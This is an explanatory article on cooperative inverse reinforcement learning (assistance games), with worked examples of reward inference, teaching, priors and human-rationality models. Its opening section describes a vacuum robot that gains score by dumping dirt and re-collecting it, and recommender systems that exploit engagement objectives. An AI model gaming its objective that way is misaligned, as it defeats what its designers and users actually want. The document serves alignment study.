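# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: how an agent should act when it cannot fully know what others want

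## The problem of acting on an objective one has not been told

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of an assistant that works for a person without knowing exactly what that person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), from the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the model as a game in which the person and the assistant receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. Later papers mostly call this an assistance game. The assistant does not have to be a machine, though nearly all of the literature is about robots or software. The model responds to a practical problem in building autonomous systems. Designers usually have to write down an objective in advance, and what they write is often wrong or incomplete.

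### Why hand-written objectives go wrong

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Its designer judges it by a performance measure, a rule that scores what happens. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig use a robot vacuum cleaner to show the trouble with such measures in their textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*. If the designer scores the robot by the amount of dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift, the robot can raise its score by tipping the dirt back onto the floor and picking it up again.

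Suppose the room holds ten units of dirt, and the robot needs one minute to pick up a unit and one minute to empty its bin onto the floor. A robot that cleans the room and stops scores 10. A robot that empties its bin whenever the floor is clean completes 43 eleven-minute rounds, collects dirt for the last seven minutes of the shift, and scores 437, but leaves three units on the floor. No plan scores higher, so a better planner would only find this plan more reliably.

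Russell and Norvig propose scoring the floor itself, with one point for each clean square at each moment and perhaps deductions for electricity and noise. The robot then has no reason to dump dirt back on the floor. But the designer still has to decide how much noise a clean square is worth. Russell and Norvig also point out that a robot that does a mediocre job all day can reach the same average cleanliness as one that cleans hard and then takes long breaks. The measure scores them equally, even if the household would prefer one to the other.

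*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) argues that a faulty objective does more harm as AI systems become more capable, because people deploy more capable systems where more is at stake, and because those systems exploit more of the gap between the written objective and the intended one. Recommendation systems, for example, maximise engagement, as their owners specified, and in doing so promote polarising or addictive content. The thesis also gives general conditions, involving shared resources, under which optimising any fixed, incomplete objective leads to arbitrarily large losses for the human.

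Mistakes about the objective are also harder to recover from than mistakes about the world, as Dylan Hadfield-Menell noted in the Future of Life Institute interview *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2019). A robot can correct a wrong model of physics by pushing something and seeing what happens, but under the usual design it has nothing to check a wrong objective against. In the assistance game, the objective is another unknown that the robot can learn about from evidence.

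### States, policies and beliefs

A state describes the world at one moment. For the vacuum robot, the state is where the robot is and which squares are dirty. An action takes the world from one state to the next, possibly with some randomness. A reward is a number that depends on the state and the actions, and the agent aims to maximize its expected total reward over time. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent has seen.

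An agent that lacks some relevant fact can hold a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the possibilities. In an assistance game the missing fact is the reward parameter, written θ, which fixes what the human wants. The assistant revises its belief by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each value of θ by the probability of the observed action if that value were the true one, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

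P(θ | action) = P(action | θ) × P(θ) ÷ [the sum of the same product over all values of θ]

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives the example of a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. Shape A needs the next block at the side, while shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the robot initially assigns a probability of 1/4 to A and 3/4 to B, and the person puts a block at the side. An efficient builder of A would do this with probability 1, and an efficient builder of B with probability 1/2. Multiplying these by the initial probabilities gives 0.25 and 0.375, and dividing each product by their sum gives 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. A is now more likely than it was before the move, but B is still more likely than A, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes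 B.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

That calculation is a small case of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that earns a lot of reward, whereas IRL starts with behaviour, assumes it is roughly optimal, and looks for the reward function behind it. Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and two years later Andrew Ng and Russell gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They also found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, which is still a difficulty for the field. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since no action is then worse than another. Ng and Russell used a heuristic to choose among the reward functions, preferring those that most sharply separate the observed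 policy from the alternatives.

The ambiguity may do little harm when the goal is to copy an expert. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives a method that performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function. The ambiguity is a bigger problem for an assistant, because an assistant often has to do things that the human did not do, and two reward functions that agree about everything the human did may disagree about those things.

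One might try to build a helper that watches a person, infers their reward function and acts on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in this plan. The first is that the robot might adopt the inferred reward function as its own. After seeing that a person wants coffee in the morning, it would then get coffee for itself. This is easy to repair by giving the robot the fixed objective "maximise this human's reward", so that it watches the person only to learn what that reward is.

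The other flaw is harder to repair. IRL assumes that the person acts efficiently, but efficient behaviour is often poor teaching. A person who makes coffee as quickly as possible shows a watching robot only one way to do it. To teach the robot to take over the job, the person would explain the steps, show where the spare coffee is, and say what to do about a pot left on the heating plate. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, and practise under guidance, making some bad coffee along the way. Standard IRL doesn't allow for this kind of teaching because it isn't an efficient way to get coffee.

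The block example shows the same fault. The robot interprets each move as if the person were not trying to tell it anything. A person who wants shape A can place a block at the side, which leaves the robot's probability for A at 0.4, or on top, which is evidence for B. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that if the robot initially gives A a probability below one third, no move by the person can stop it from building B, however rational it assumes the person to be.

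### The assistance game in words

An assistance game drops that assumption and models the person as a second decision-maker. Both players receive the same reward at every step, and each sees what the other does. The person knows θ, while the assistant starts with only a prior belief about it.

Suppose an assistant must bring a human either coffee or tea. The right drink gives both players a payoff of 10 and the wrong one gives 0, and the assistant puts the probability that the human wants coffee at 0.6. If nobody communicates, the assistant brings coffee and the average payoff is 6. Now suppose the human can speak up, which reduces the payoff by 1. A human who wants tea gains by speaking, since 9 is better than 0, and one who wants coffee can stay silent. If the assistant understands this arrangement, it takes silence to mean coffee, and the average rises to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6. If the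 human never volunteers anything, the assistant does better to ask, since a question that also reduces the payoff by 1 brings the average to 9.

Because the players share a reward that only the human knows, the human has a reason to teach and the assistant has a reason to learn, without either being told to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues single this out as a key property of the model. The human's action affects both the world and the assistant's belief about the reward, and the effect on belief matters to the human because the assistant's later actions contribute to the reward they share.

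The example also shows why a designer cannot simply replace the unknown objective with its average. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, allows this when no further evidence can arrive, because the assistant then has an ordinary problem with a definite objective. In the example, the best it can do in that case is 6. When evidence can arrive, averaging at the outset loses the value of that evidence, which here is up to 3.6. Russell therefore treats the fixed objective as an extreme special case, suitable when people can state what they want completely and correctly.

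In the 2019 interview, Hadfield-Menell described the change as one of where to draw the box around the agent. In the older theory the box contains only the machine, while in CIRL it also contains the human, so a solution consists of a teaching strategy and a learning strategy. Designers had worked this way for years without including it in the theory. They write an objective, watch what the system does, edit the objective and run the system again.

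### From hidden goals to assistance games

The idea of helping someone whose goal is hidden predates the 2016 paper. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) defined a hidden-goal Markov decision process. At the start of an episode, a person picks a goal from a finite set, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but not the goal, and tries to maximise a total reward that the two share. In two game-like computer environments and a tool for finding folders on a desktop computer, such assistants substantially reduced their users' effort.

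Fern and colleagues' model already has a shared reward that only one side knows, but it leaves out the person's side of the decision. It represents the person by a fixed policy, which gives the probability of each action for a given state and goal and need not be optimal in any sense. Because the policy takes no account of what the assistant believes, the person has no reason to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regarded this treatment of the person as the key difference from their own model.

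In practice, the difference can be smaller. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies assistance games to assistants that ask clarifying questions. Its method first fixes a model of the user, then searches for the assistant's best policy for interacting with that model. In the experiments, the user model is a language model prompted to play the user. Because the user model is fixed in advance, it must already include any teaching the user does.

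The name changed gradually from CIRL to "assistance game". Russell (2020) already used the newer name in *2020 Progress Report*, an account of the work of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and gave CIRL as the original term. Hadfield-Menell kept CIRL in his thesis a year later for the base case of one human and one assistant. "Assistance game" has since become common for the whole family, including variants such as the repeated game in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), where the human's preference can differ from round to round.

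### Employees and raters

Economists study a similar problem. In a principal–agent model, an employer (the principal) sets incentives so that an employee (the agent) will serve the employer's profit. Incentives misfire here too, as when a university rewards good grades in the hope of producing knowledge and also gets organised cheating. But the incentives have to work on the employee's own desires, and the assistant in an assistance game has none. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute the misalignment entirely to missing information, since a designer who could write out the correct reward function could simply program it in. The theory therefore needs no wages or penalties, only a way to get the information across. This assumes that the designers succeeded in building an assistant that maximises the human's reward. If training has left the system with some other objective, the economists'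 model may fit better.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback differs in another way, because the developer trains the system to produce outputs that people approve of. People show approval by giving an output a thumbs-up or picking the better of two. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac object that approval is an imperfect proxy that tends to neglect a decision's later effects. For example, a rater can approve of a travel plan that will make the traveller miss a train. The system also learns from ratings only during training, whereas Russell takes the main feature of the newer model to be that the machine receives information about human preferences while it is in use. Still, Hadfield-Menell counts comparisons between two alternatives as a form of teaching, so one can describe training on ratings as an assistance game in which the human may only rate and the assistant learns only during training.

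### Several people, and objectives nobody can state

The basic game has one human with one objective. An assistant whose actions affect several people would still have to choose between their interests even if it inferred all of their reward functions correctly.

Russell assumes that even a single person may be unable to articulate their values and needs, so he wants machines to respond to evidence of every sort, from requests and commands to inaction. That may help with wants that people have but cannot put into words, though it helps less with wants they have yet to discover. In the 2016 game, the human knows θ fully from the first move and θ never changes, which Hadfield-Menell said in the interview is not an accurate model of the world. CIRL does not cover the more complex case of someone who learns their own preferences through experience. If preferences can also change, it is unclear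 whether the assistant should serve the person of 2022 or the person of 2035, to use Russell's example. The assistant could also make its task easier by gradually shaping the person's preferences into ones that are simpler to satisfy.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more basic objection, using an argument from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. If some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them, then the "true utility function" that the assistant tries to estimate does not exist. The mathematics partly supports this objection, because the assistant can be uncertain about which function a person has but not about whether the person has one. Its belief spreads a total probability of one over the candidate values of θ, and no observation can shift any of that probability to the possibility that all of them are wrong. Hadfield-Menell would probably accept much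 of this, since he has called preferences "ultimately a fiction of some kind", though a useful one, and described θ as an encoding of what one would like the system to do. On that reading, the game suits someone who wants something fairly definite, such as a drink or a shape made of blocks. It is much less clear that a single θ could represent everything a person values.

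## Writing the task down as a game

One θ may not capture all of a person's values, but a designer using an assistance game still has to decide what θ stands for in the task and then define the rest of the game around it. A CIRL game has eight parts in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' definition, and a small example from their paper shows what each part does. A person needs paperclips and staples. The person makes two items while the assistant watches, and then the assistant makes a much larger batch alone.

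| Piece | What it is | In the office-supplies game |
|---|---|---|
| S | the set of world states | how many paperclips and staples the person owns, and which round it is |
| Aᴴ | the human's actions | two paperclips, one of each, or two staples |
| Aᴿ | the assistant's actions | 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | new items join the pile, with no randomness |
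| Θ | the set of values that θ may take | every number from 0 to 1 |
| R | the reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple |
| P₀ | the prior, a joint distribution over the starting state and θ | no items yet, and every θ equally likely |
| γ | the discount factor, between 0 and 1 | 1, so the later batch counts in full |

The game begins with a starting state and θ drawn at random from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ, which stays the same for the rest of the game. At each step the two see the current state and choose their actions at the same time. Each then sees what the other did, both receive the reward, and T gives the next state. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as a reward now, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much.

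Both players receive the reward, but the assistant cannot see it. The assistant's policy may depend on past states and actions, and the human's policy may depend on those and on θ. Neither policy may depend on past rewards. If the assistant could see the reward for two paperclips, which is 2θ, it could halve the number to get θ and learn what the person wants.

### The assistant's batch

The game is easiest to solve from the end. A batch of p paperclips and q staples is worth θp + (1 − θ)q. The assistant doesn't know θ, so it uses the expected value, mp + (1 − m)q, where m is the mean of its belief about θ. The expected value is 90m for 90 paperclips, 50 for 50 of each, and 90(1 − m) for 90 staples. The assistant should therefore make paperclips if m is above 5/9, staples if m is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between.

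Suppose the human makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3. When the assistant sees two staples, it believes that θ lies between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. Ninety staples then have an expected value of 75, compared with 50 for the mixed batch and 15 for paperclips. The spread of the belief around 1/6 does not affect these values.

Theorem 2 of the CIRL paper extends this to every apprenticeship game, in which the assistant first learns and then acts alone. When acting alone, the best assistant behaves as if θ were equal to the mean of its belief. This result is easy to misapply, because the assistant has to average the reward, and averaging θ is equivalent only if the reward is linear in θ, as it is for office supplies. Suppose θ = 1 means coffee, 2 means tea and 3 means juice. An assistant that considers coffee and juice equally likely, and rules out tea, has a mean θ of 2. If it acted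 on that mean, it would bring tea, which the person certainly doesn't want.

As in the coffee-and-tea game, averaging is right only once no more evidence can arrive. An assistant that is sure θ is 0.5 and one that gives equal odds to 0 and 1 should then both make 50 of each. But the second assistant would gain 40 from learning θ before it started, while the first would gain nothing.

### The human's two items

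In this literature, an expert takes the action with the highest immediate reward and ignores what the assistant might learn from it. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), two paperclips are worth 2θ, and one of each is worth 1. An expert therefore makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. An expert has a reason to make one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5, because all three options are then worth the same.

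An assistant that expects an expert infers from two staples that θ is below 0.5. Its mean estimate of θ is then 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, it responds to two paperclips by making 90 paperclips, and to one of each by making 50 of each.

Now the human can look ahead. Making two staples leads to 92 staples in all, worth 92(1 − θ). Making two paperclips leads to 92 paperclips, worth 92θ. Making one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51θ + 51(1 − θ) = 51 whatever θ is. The mixed pair beats two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), or θ > 41/92 (about 0.446). It beats two paperclips when θ < 51/92 (about 0.554).

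At θ = 0.49, the expert makes two staples and earns 46.92 in total, while a human who makes one paperclip and one staple earns 51. The expert's choice earns 0.02 more in the first round and 4.1 less in the second.

The assistant has no reason to change its policy in response. Two staples now imply that θ is below 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22, so 90 staples are still the best batch. Each policy is a best response to the other, so the pair is an equilibrium.

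More generally, Theorem 3 states that there are apprenticeship games in which br(br(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ, where πᴱ is the expert's policy and br(π) is the best response to a policy π. If the assistant responds as well as it can to an expert, the human may do better by no longer acting as one. Since the best response to an expert is to infer θ by IRL and act on the mean, deploying an IRL system gives its users a reason to break the assumption that they act as experts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to do so.

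### How much the teaching is worth

With every θ equally likely, the average total rewards are as follows.

| Arrangement | Average reward |
|---|---|
| The assistant ignores what the human made | 51.50 |
| The human acts as an expert and the assistant infers θ | 69.00 |
| The human looks ahead, with thresholds at 41/92 and 51/92 | 69.27 |
| The assistant knows θ from the start | 69.28 |

Looking ahead adds 25/92, or about 0.27, an increase of 0.4 per cent. The human acts differently from the expert for only about one in nine values of θ, and gains at most 5 in those cases. This small gain is weak evidence about teaching in general, because in this game the expert's two items already give the assistant nearly everything it needs. If the assistant could not make the mixed batch, the gain would disappear, because the human would have no use for a signal that means "somewhere in the middle".

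Theorem 3 only establishes that such games exist, which a single example is enough to prove. The same paper's navigation experiment suggests how much the choice of demonstration can matter. A simulated human steers a robot across a grid for the first half of the game, and the robot steers alone for the second half. The reward is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features of the map, and θ is the list of weights. After expert demonstrations, the robot's regret compared with a robot that knew θ was 11.3 with 3 features and 16.1 with 10. After demonstrations computed to teach, it was 0.2 and 4.3. In the paper's illustrated example, the expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the map. When the simulated human is teaching, it also visits the other area of high reward.

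The example also has a second equilibrium, in which the players use the opposite code. The human makes two staples to ask for 90 paperclips, and the assistant makes the paperclips. At θ = 0.9 this earns 81.2, slightly less than the 82.8 earned with the ordinary code. If the human uses the ordinary code and the assistant expects the opposite one, they earn 10.8. Nobody is likely to make that mistake with paperclips, but many tasks have no obvious code. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the optimal policy pair as the best the two players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human sees θ, and leave how to reach such an agreement to later work.

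### What θ may range over

One number is enough for the office supplies because only one thing is in doubt. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that most earlier assistance games were nearly as small, with around ten possible values of θ or fewer. The paper's assistant helps a player build a house in Minecraft, a video game about placing blocks. There θ is the complete plan of the house, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells that can each hold one of ten block types, counting air. The paper estimates that there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Placing or breaking a block earns +1 if it brings the grid closer to the plan and −1 if it takes the grid further away.

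For programming, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest making θ a set of tests that the finished code should pass. If the human cannot see some of the tests, the assistant still gains by looking for bugs the human would miss. For a chat assistant, θ could be a written description of a task, with a second language model judging whether the conversation completed it. Such descriptions are easy to collect and can cover almost any task, but the judge's mistakes become part of the reward function.

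The game can also be written without a list of parameters. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) places the prior on whole utility functions, using a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The designer no longer has to name the features that matter, but does have to choose a covariance function, which sets how strongly the values of two similar options are correlated.

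A wide range of possible values for θ is more likely to include the true one, but it gives the assistant more to learn. In the office-supplies game, the human's three actions can sort the values of θ into at most three groups, however many values there are. Exact Bayesian reasoning over every possible world and value function is also intractable, as Carey (2017) points out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, so a real system has to leave things out. If it leaves out something the person cares about, such as the colour of the paperclips, it can keep making wrong choices however long it learns, as Hadfield-Menell showed in a related model.

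A well-chosen Θ does not protect against a wrong R, and neither does better evidence about θ. In one of Carey's examples, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, and a safe action is worth 1. The assistant should take the risk when θ is 0 and play safe when it is 1. But there is a 0.1 probability that the designers made a sign error, in which case the assistant values the risky action at 2 + 52θ and prefers it at either value of θ. Even if the assistant always learns θ correctly, the average reward is 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × (−24) = −1.05, whereas always playing safe would earn 1.

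### Choosing the prior

A uniform prior can favor some preferences over others, depending on how the designer has written θ. Suppose that in the office-supplies game the designer describes the preference by the ratio of a paperclip's value to a staple's, and makes every ratio from 0 to 10 equally likely. Nine-tenths of the prior now falls on people who prefer paperclips, and the mean of θ is about 0.76 instead of 0.5. Before it has seen anything, this assistant would make 90 paperclips, while the original one would make 50 of each.

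If examples of real goals exist, they can supply the prior. Laidlaw and colleagues draw their goals from a dataset of Minecraft houses and hold some houses out for testing. Houses have much in common, so an assistant can dig out a foundation before it knows much about the particular house. People may, however, want something unlike anything in the data.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* assumes no prior over the human's preferences. They may change arbitrarily from round to round, as long as the sequence is fixed before play begins. The paper compares the players' total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight. Without a prior, the designer can't build in a wrong guess about what people want, but the assistant needs many rounds to learn how to respond.

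The worst error is to give the true objective a prior probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, so no evidence can raise it above zero. Suppose the designer is certain that nobody prefers staples and makes θ uniform between 0.5 and 1. A person with θ = 0.2 then makes two staples. If the assistant expects a perfect expert, it gives this action a probability of zero, and it can't update its beliefs without dividing by zero.

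That case is fortunate because somebody will notice. Most assistants allow for human error. Carey's, for example, assumes that the human acts at random with some fixed probability below 1 per cent. Such an assistant treats the two staples as a slip. A slip is equally likely at every θ it considers possible, so its belief does not change, and a hundred more demonstrations would not change it either. The mean stays at 0.75 and the assistant makes 90 paperclips. These are worth 18 to this person, while 90 staples would have been worth 72.

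A very low probability is much less harmful than zero. If the assistant initially gives the truth a probability of 0.01, and each observation is ten times as likely under the truth as under the alternatives, that probability rises to about 0.5 after two observations and 0.99 after four.

A designer can look for faults in the assistant's model by checking its predictions. If the human keeps doing something the model classes as a rare mistake, something is wrong with the model. Carey discusses a proposal like this, in which the assistant obeys the human for a fixed number of steps and then checks how well its model predicted the orders. Carey objects that a system that guards against only some kinds of modelling error remains exposed to the rest.

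In the 2016 definition, the prior P₀ is a joint distribution over the starting state and θ, so the starting state can be evidence about θ. If a kettle is already on the stove, the person may be more likely to want tea. Hadfield-Menell's thesis uses separate distributions for the state and θ, which excludes this kind of evidence.

### Who moves first, and who sees what

When both players move at once, the human's first action comes too late to inform the assistant's first action. If the coffee-and-tea game had only one step, with both players moving at once, the human would gain nothing by speaking, and the average payoff would be 6 instead of 9.6. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore let the human move first within each step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues get the same effect in the office-supplies game, where the assistant's action has no effect in the first round and the human's has none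 in the second.

The order of moves matters only if the assistant's best move depends on θ. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block game, the best move doesn't depend on θ, because both shapes need a block at the side. A robot that always puts its block there leaves the human free to finish either shape, so the pair earns the full reward of 2 whoever moves first and whatever the robot believes. The robot that failed in this game failed because it acted on its inference. Before crediting a good result to learning, a designer should therefore work out how well the best assistant that ignores the human would do.

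Other variants change what the assistant sees. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, it sees the reward after each round, so it can learn from its own mistakes even if the human teaches it nothing. This suits tasks with a measurable outcome better than tasks where the "reward" is a person's rating. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) assumes that the assistant will learn the true reward function after some delay. Until then, the assistant has to weigh the reward it expects now against staying able to pursue whichever objective turns out to be true.

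Whoever writes the game also chooses how much the human knows. Hadfield-Menell's thesis includes a game in which the human does not know at first which of several options is best, and finds out by having the assistant try them. The two can still learn as fast as possible if the human uses each order only to tell the assistant what the results have been so far. But this strategy can do arbitrarily badly if the assistant interprets the orders differently than the human intended.

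## Interpreting what people do

An assistant cannot see θ. To learn about it from what a person does, the assistant needs a model of how people with different values of θ would act, because Bayes' rule requires the probability of the observed action under each θ. Two assistants with different models can therefore draw different conclusions from the same action.

### The Boltzmann model

The block example in the opening section assumed a builder who never makes a mistake. Most work in the field assumes instead that people are Boltzmann-rational, which means that they choose better actions more often but sometimes err:

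P(a | θ) = exp(β × Q(a; θ)) ÷ [the sum of exp(β × Q(a′; θ)) over all available actions a′]

Here Q(a; θ) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a, and β is the rationality coefficient. The person chooses at random when β = 0, and the probability that they choose the best action approaches one as β grows. In the office-supplies game, a person with θ = 0.3 gets a reward of 1.4 from making two staples, 1 from making one of each and 0.6 from making two paperclips. They make two staples 47 per cent of the time if β is 1 and 87 per cent of the time if β is 5.

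Only the product of β and a difference in value affects the result, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten. A value of β copied from another task therefore means little by itself. The meaning of λ also varies between papers. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), λ near zero means a nearly perfect person, while in the 2016 CIRL paper λ = 0 means a person who acts at random.

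Overestimating β does more damage than underestimating it, according to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022). Suppose a person picks the better of two drinks 73 per cent of the time, which corresponds to β = 1 if the drinks differ in value by 1. An assistant that starts at even odds and uses the right β will be 73 per cent sure of the person's preference after one choice. If it assumes β = 5, it will be 99 per cent sure but still wrong 27 per cent of the time, and it will have little reason to ask. An assistant that assumes too low a β only needs more evidence than necessary.

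Ghosal and colleagues estimate β by having people pursue a reward function that the assistant already knows, then choosing the β that makes their behaviour most probable. In simulated grid worlds, this worked about as well as knowing the true β, and much better than a default of 1 when the simulated person was very noisy. In their study with seven people, slippery controls made it hard to demonstrate a route, but people could easily say which of two routes was better. Fitting β helped the assistant learn from the demonstrations but made no difference for the comparisons, which people got nearly all right anyway. A designer who uses several kinds of feedback should therefore fit a separate β for each.

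However, β only describes random error, and people also err systematically. Fitting β helped with simulated people who were short-sighted, but not with optimists who overrated the chance of good outcomes. In *Human irrationality* (2021), biases hurt inference far less when the assistant knew about them than when it wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality. One simulated person in that paper looks only a few steps ahead and walks to a reward at the bottom of a grid, because the reward at the top is too far away to notice. An assistant that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the top reward cannot be much bigger. Some biases also leave several values of θ equally plausible (see the next section).

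No model of human behaviour will ever be perfect, so it matters how much small errors in the model affect the inferred reward. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, constructed tiny adversarial errors that make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. They also identified assumptions they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model.

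The Boltzmann formula is also sensitive to how the designer lists the options. If a person can go left or right and the routes are equally good, the formula gives each a probability of 0.5. *LESS is More* (2020) points out that if the designer lists three nearly identical routes on the right, the probability of going left drops to 0.25, although nothing about the person has changed. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid this in their block game by treating placements as the same action if they differ only by rotating or shifting the whole structure.

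### Acting alone, teaching, and reading actions as teaching

The Boltzmann model does not specify what a person is trying to achieve with an action. Milli and Dragan (2019) illustrate this in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* with a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement and must learn from a demonstration whether it may also walk on the grass. Both routes reach the goal equally well.

If the grass is allowed, a person who ignores the robot takes either route with probability 1/2. If it is forbidden, they take the pavement. A literal assistant that starts at even odds and sees the person on the pavement therefore lowers its probability that the grass is allowed to 1/3.

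A pedagogic human anticipates this inference and always walks on the grass when it is allowed, since that removes all doubt. A pragmatic assistant expects this, so when it sees them on the pavement, it concludes that the grass is forbidden.

This gives a ladder of models, each built on the one before. Papers number and name them differently.

| Model | What it takes for granted | Milli and Dragan's name | Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's name |
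|---|---|---|---|
| Human acting alone | nothing about the assistant | literal human, H₀ | H0 |
| Literal assistant | the human acts alone | literal robot, R₀ | R1 |
| Pedagogic human | the assistant is literal | pedagogic human, H₁ | H2 |
| Pragmatic assistant | the human is pedagogic | pedagogic robot, R₁ | R3 |

The person and the assistant can each be wrong about the other. If the person ignores the assistant and happens to take the pavement, a pragmatic assistant will wrongly conclude that the grass is not allowed. If the person is teaching and the assistant is literal, it will still assign a one-in-three probability to the grass being allowed when it is not.

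### Teaching a literal assistant

The grid-navigation experiment from the previous section paired a pedagogic human with a literal robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew 500 reward parameters at random, with weights between −1 and 1, and gave the robot an expert demonstration and an instructive one for each. The robot interpreted both using maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes a noisily optimal human acting alone, and then had to collect reward from a random starting square.

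To produce an instructive demonstration, the simulated human first worked out the feature totals that the robot would expect to see from someone with the true θ. It then chose the path that maximised

[reward along the path] − η × [squared distance between the path's feature totals and the expected ones]

where η sets how much reward the human will give up in order to be understood. Instructive demonstrations did better on all three of the paper's measures, which were the robot's regret, the error in its inferred rewards, and the difference between the behaviour implied by the inferred weights and by the true ones. The robot used the same method throughout, so the improvement came entirely from the human's choice of path. The simulated human did, however, know exactly how the robot would interpret each path, and real users will not.

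A follow-up experiment varied how rational the robot expected the human to be, and regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. If the robot expects random behaviour, it learns nothing from the human's actions. If it expects perfect behaviour, many values of θ predict the same path, and the human cannot show the robot which one is right.

The office-supplies game shows the same effect. A perfect expert makes two staples at both θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.4, so seeing two staples does not help an assistant choose between these values. If the assistant assumes β = 2, it gives two staples a probability of 0.80 at θ = 0.1 and 0.47 at θ = 0.4. Seeing two staples then favours θ = 0.1 by a factor of 1.7, because someone with a strong preference is less likely to make a mistake.

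### When both sides reason about each other

If the robot expects the human to teach, the human can take that into account, the robot can take that into account in turn, and so on without end. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) avoids this regress by looking for an equilibrium, in which the human's rule for acting and the robot's rule for interpreting fit each other. The human still follows the Boltzmann formula, but Q now depends on the robot's belief as well as on the state of the world. An action that corrects the robot's belief gains value because the robot will then be more useful, even though the human gets no separate reward for teaching.

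This makes the definition circular. The value of an action depends on how it changes the robot's belief, which depends on how likely the human is to take that action under each θ, which depends on the action's value. Fisac and colleagues resolve this circularity one step at a time, working backwards from the end of the game.

In one example, a person and a robot prepare a meal together. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach. Salad needs chopped tomatoes, chopped spinach and toasted bread. Both can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée and toast. The person wants soup, while the robot starts out expecting salad. On the second turn, the person waits. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it switches to soup and the meal succeeds. A literal robot assumes that the person acts as though the robot already knew the dish,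 so it never works out that the person wants soup, even though the person does the same things with both robots.

Fisac and colleagues also computed how often the person and the robot would cook the right dish from four options if the robot starts with no information about which dish the person wants.

| | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | Perfectly rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human acting alone, literal robot | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
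| Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

A fairly noisy human (β = 2.5) with mutual reasoning does about as well as a perfect one without it. But in both rows the simulated human behaves just as the robot expects, so the table doesn't show what a pragmatic robot would do with a person who isn't teaching.

There can also be more than one equilibrium, as with the reversed code for paperclips and staples. Fisac and colleagues note that people tend to settle on the most obvious code, but their theory does not yet explain how a robot should find it.

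### A limit on what a literal assistant can learn

The robot in the block game from the opening section is a literal assistant, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give a formula for the most it can learn from one move. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, and shape B needs one there and one on top. If b is the robot's initial probability for A, its probability after seeing a block at the side is

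b ÷ [b + (1 − b)/2] = 2b/(1 + b)

If b is 0.2, the result is only 0.33, so a person who wants A cannot stop the robot from building B.

The robot cannot become certain that the goal is A, because everything a person would do for A also makes sense for B. Human error is not the cause, since the formula describes the limit as β goes to infinity. In general, if the true goal has k best moves and these are among the m best moves for the only alternative, the probability of the true goal cannot rise above mb ÷ [mb + k(1 − b)]. When both goals have the same best moves, the robot learns nothing.

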